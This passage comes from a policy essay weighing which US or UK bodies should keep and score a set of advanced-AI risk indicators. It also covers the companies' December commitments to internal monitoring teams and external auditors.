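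Permanent bodies would be better owners of the set. NSA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI-related incidents from several bodies, including its own Super Intelligence Security Center and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that is apparently the federal AI testing body under a new name. The centre at the institute could keep the public part of the set while the NSA handled the classified part, though the NSA's interest in hacking might crowd out attention to automated research. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* suggests a possible office in the National Security Council to track advanced AI. That office would be close to decision-makers, but a new president could easily abolish it.

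The Justice Department is a poor choice to own an indicator set because companies would be wary of volunteering bad news to prosecutors. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's new task force, its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates law enforcement. Industry could also own a set. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body would have the best data, but also the strongest temptation to choose thresholds that suit industry.

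In Britain it is easier to choose who should keep the indicator log, because the AI Security Institute already tests advanced systems and worked on the 2026 scenarios. The Government Office for Science, which wrote the scenarios, could score the log so that the institute doesn't grade its own judgments.

The American force has little time to act before companies set their own standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, less than two weeks before the force's 120 days run out. Each company has a reason to choose standards that it already meets. The force could still use its report to ask every auditor for the same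 few readings each quarter, measured against thresholds set by the government.
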